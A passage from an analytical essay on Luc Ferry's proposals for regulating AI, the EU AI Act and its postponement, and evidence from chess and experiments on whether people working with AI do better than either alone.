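The newspaper doesn't report who Ferry thinks should make the rules. In 2016 he wanted international regulation, but a single country could adopt any of these three measures. People could, however, evade its labelling rule by posting from abroad. The newspaper also doesn't mention penalties or who would check the labels. Anonymous accounts are the only thing Ferry clearly wants to forbid.

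That ban could mean that everyone has to post under their real name, or that platforms check each user's identity and reveal it only to a court. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users before letting them post, but its Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012 because it saw no significant fall in illegal posts. In 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of a Korean portal and its social network, which shows the danger of collecting so many identities. Checks would help the police trace a teenager who posts a deepfake of a classmate, but would do little against a foreign fraudster with a stolen identity.

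### The EU AI Act in late 2026

The EU has gone much further into detail. Its AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, with duties that start in phases. As Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l’intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, explains, it covers private and public organisations anywhere in the world if their systems or models are sold or used in the EU. Most of its rules depend on what people use the AI for:

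| Risk | Examples | Rule | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, reading employees' emotions | Ban, with some exceptions | February 2025 |
| High | Sorting job applications, marking exams, AI in medical devices | Risk management, good data, records, human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that it is AI | August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No special duties | – |

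Arnould, in *Comprendre l'AI Act*, also lists cognitive manipulation among the banned practices.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as LLMs, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Its developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission enforces these duties and has been able to fine developers since August 2026. National authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules.

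The high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026. Guillou (2026) points out in *L’Europe réglemente l’innovation avant de lui permettre d’exister* that the EU postponed them by 16 to 24 months six days before they were due to start. Counting from 2 August 2026, the new dates match those the Commission proposed in 2025, December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original Act already gave those products until August 2027, so their delay is in effect one year.

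Ferry's labelling rule, as O Popular reports it, covers any content in which someone used AI. The EU AI Act already requires some of this. Developers must mark AI output in a form that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI generated or altered it. But the Act exempts text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. So many people use AI to correct their spelling or translate a paragraph that Ferry's broader rule would soon put a label on nearly everything, and readers would stop noticing the labels.

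His other two rules fall outside the AI Act. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 generally protects platforms from liability for illegal posts they don't know about, provided they act once they do know. It doesn't ban anonymous accounts. Joint liability would go further than this law if it made platforms answer for posts before anyone had reported them. Brazil's Supreme Court moved in this direction in June 2025, five months before Ferry spoke in the country.

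O Popular records no comment from Ferry on the AI Act, even though Gabriele Mazzini, whom the newspaper calls the Act's author, was on the programme of the same conference. Ferry has complained for years that politicians don't understand technology, but that isn't enough to call him a critic of the Act. His 2019 worry about Europe's absence from the AI race predates the Act and doesn't show whether he blames regulation for that absence.

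### Competitiveness and safety

Many others do blame regulation. Jacquemelle (2023) reports that Arthur Mensch, founder of the French AI company Mistral, warned that the draft law could hamper innovation in Europe, and that President Macron, on stage with him, agreed. In an open letter, 150 business leaders, scientists and others in AI said the law might threaten Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. The complaint has continued since the negotiations ended. In Atlantico's *L'IA va-t-elle nous tuer… ou juste laisser l'Europe sur le bas-côté ?* (2026), Marcel Salathé of the Swiss university EPFL argues that the real danger of AI is that Europe will miss the revolution.

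Europe is certainly behind in AI, but this is poor evidence against the AI Act. SKEMA Publika (2025) cites a speech of 18 February 2025 in which Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, said that eight of the ten leading language models came from the United States and the other two from China. The Act's bans had applied for about two weeks by then, and its duties for general-purpose models were still six months away. Companies may have held back because they saw the rules coming, but American and Chinese developers who sell in Europe have to follow the same rules. Europe's shortage of venture capital and computing power probably explains more of the gap.

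Guillou argues more convincingly that the postponement is an admission that the EU wrote the rule before it knew what it was regulating. He is partly right, because the Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. But the Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. That is a serious planning failure, but it doesn't show that the duties themselves are wrong.

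On the other side, Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023), in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position*, joined eleven other AI specialists in urging the EU not to give up ambitious rules for generative AI. Barichella (2025) considers the Act an imperfect but real attempt by democratic institutions to regain control of a sector that some fear will become uncontrollable. In the interview *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »* (Jourdin, 2026), Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne University, expects major risks if there are no safeguards.

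All this supports having some rules, but it doesn't show that these particular rules work. The high-risk duties haven't started, so nobody can measure their benefits, and critics can't yet point to much harm from them beyond the cost of preparing. The two camps also often talk about different parts of the law. A small company that sells recruitment software worries about the high-risk duties, while people who fear losing control of AI care mostly about the largest models. The EU could simplify the high-risk duties without changing the rules for the largest models.

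### Ferry's version of complementarity

Ferry said in Goiânia that AI will not replace humans in the domain of values. In O Popular's *IA não será capaz de superar os humanos no âmbito dos valores*, he says that an AI can have opinions about values only because humans have "aligned" it with a moral view of the world that it did not choose. On this view, machines help people do what people have decided is worth doing.

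People don't choose their upbringing either, but Ferry would reply that they can break with it later. A bigger problem is that "humans" here means a few thousand employees of a few companies. Ferry saw this and warned about the differing viewpoints of those who program the tools. His concern is a good reason for public rules about AI, but it doesn't give companies a reason to keep employing people such as accountants.

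Ferry expects AI to complement some workers and replace many others. He thinks people will remain irreplaceable in looking after and educating children, in creative work and in some manual skills. But he also lists literature and the visual arts among the fields where AI is eliminating jobs, along with translation, medical diagnosis, legal work and journalism. He has dropped his 2019 argument that new products will keep creating enough employment. He now says the new jobs are for highly trained people, such as programmers and cybersecurity specialists, and won't make up for those that disappear.

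Ferry's advice on schooling is surprisingly thin for a former education minister. O Popular doesn't report what schools should teach the children he would steer towards work with people, or what employers should do for their current staff. The AI Act is more demanding of employers, who must inform staff before using a high-risk system on them and assign a competent person to oversee it. The postponement covers these duties too.

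Whether a person and an AI do better together is a factual question. The pair can be compared with the person working alone or with the AI working alone. The second comparison matters more for jobs, because a company that gets equally good results from the AI alone has little reason to pay for the person.

### What happened in chess

Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. The following year he helped launch "advanced chess", in which each player may consult a computer during the game. In this format, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier without computers. Both players used computers to spot tactical tricks, so Kasparov lost much of his advantage.

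In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary PCs won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that the amateurs won because they had a better method. They knew which positions to examine more deeply and which program to trust when the programs disagreed. For some years, a good human-computer team could beat the best program playing alone.

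Then the programs improved, and the human had less and less to correct. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat the leading program Stockfish in a 100-game match without losing a game. Today a grandmaster who overrules a top program is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. A careful player might still add something there, but this rarely changes the result.

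Some simple arithmetic shows why the advantage disappears. Suppose an AI makes 100 decisions and a person checks them. She corrects half of its mistakes, but she also wrongly overrules 5% of its correct decisions. Working alone, she would get 75 right. (These numbers are invented.)

| AI alone | Mistakes she corrects | Correct decisions she spoils | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 4 | 86 |
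| 90 | 5 | 4.5 | 90.5 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 4.95 | 94.55 |

The pair does better than the person alone in every row, but in the last row it does worse than the AI alone. In general, a person who corrects a share *f* of the AI's mistakes and wrongly changes a share *s* of its correct decisions helps only if (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *as*, where *a* is the probability that the AI is right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, *f* has to be more than four times *s*. At 99%, it has to be more than 99 times *s*, so the person should hardly ever intervene.

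Chess is an extreme case because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. A manager deciding whom to promote may know things about the team that nobody has written down. That knowledge will still be useful when programs improve, unless someone gives them the same information.

### Experiments with people and AI

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 370 results available by mid-2023 from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare very different tasks, they expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

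Combinations of people and AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination did better than about 74% of unaided people. But the combinations did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Adding the AI helped where people were better than the AI, but adding people lowered the result where the AI was better.

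In one of the experiments, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Both results would look like successes if the combined score were compared only with that of people working alone.

Many encouraging figures about AI at work lack that comparison. A 2024 seminar report by OFCE, an economic research centre at Sciences Po in Paris, cites a 14% rise in productivity with generative AI and, from another study, a 40% cut in the time graduates needed for writing tasks. Weaker workers tended to catch up with stronger ones. These figures are good evidence that AI helps workers, but a company could also see them as a reason to pay less for experience.

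The experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analysed mostly predate chatbots, and few involved creating something, a type of task where human-AI combinations seemed to do somewhat better. Newer studies with LLMs have found the same problem in medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

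Patients seem to have even more trouble. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. The LLMs alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people relying on whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out important symptoms or failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models dated from 2024 or earlier. A newer one might help patients by asking better questions, but greater accuracy also makes it harder for a doctor to improve on its answer.

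Dividing the work differently may help more than asking a person to check everything. Normally, two radiologists read every breast cancer screening scan. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, an AI sorted one group's scans by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest, guided by the AI's markings. Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in this group, with 44% fewer readings. The trial shows that hospitals can organise complementarity well enough to help patients while using far less of radiologists' time, but it doesn't show that the radiologists were still necessary, because it didn't test the AI alone.

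These results are awkward for the AI Act, because its rules for high-risk systems rely on human oversight. The Act requires that overseers stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, but the results on hotel reviews and diagnoses suggest that people also trust it too little. An overseer may still be worth having even if she makes decisions slightly less accurate, because someone who has lost a job or a loan needs a person who can hear an appeal and answer for the result.
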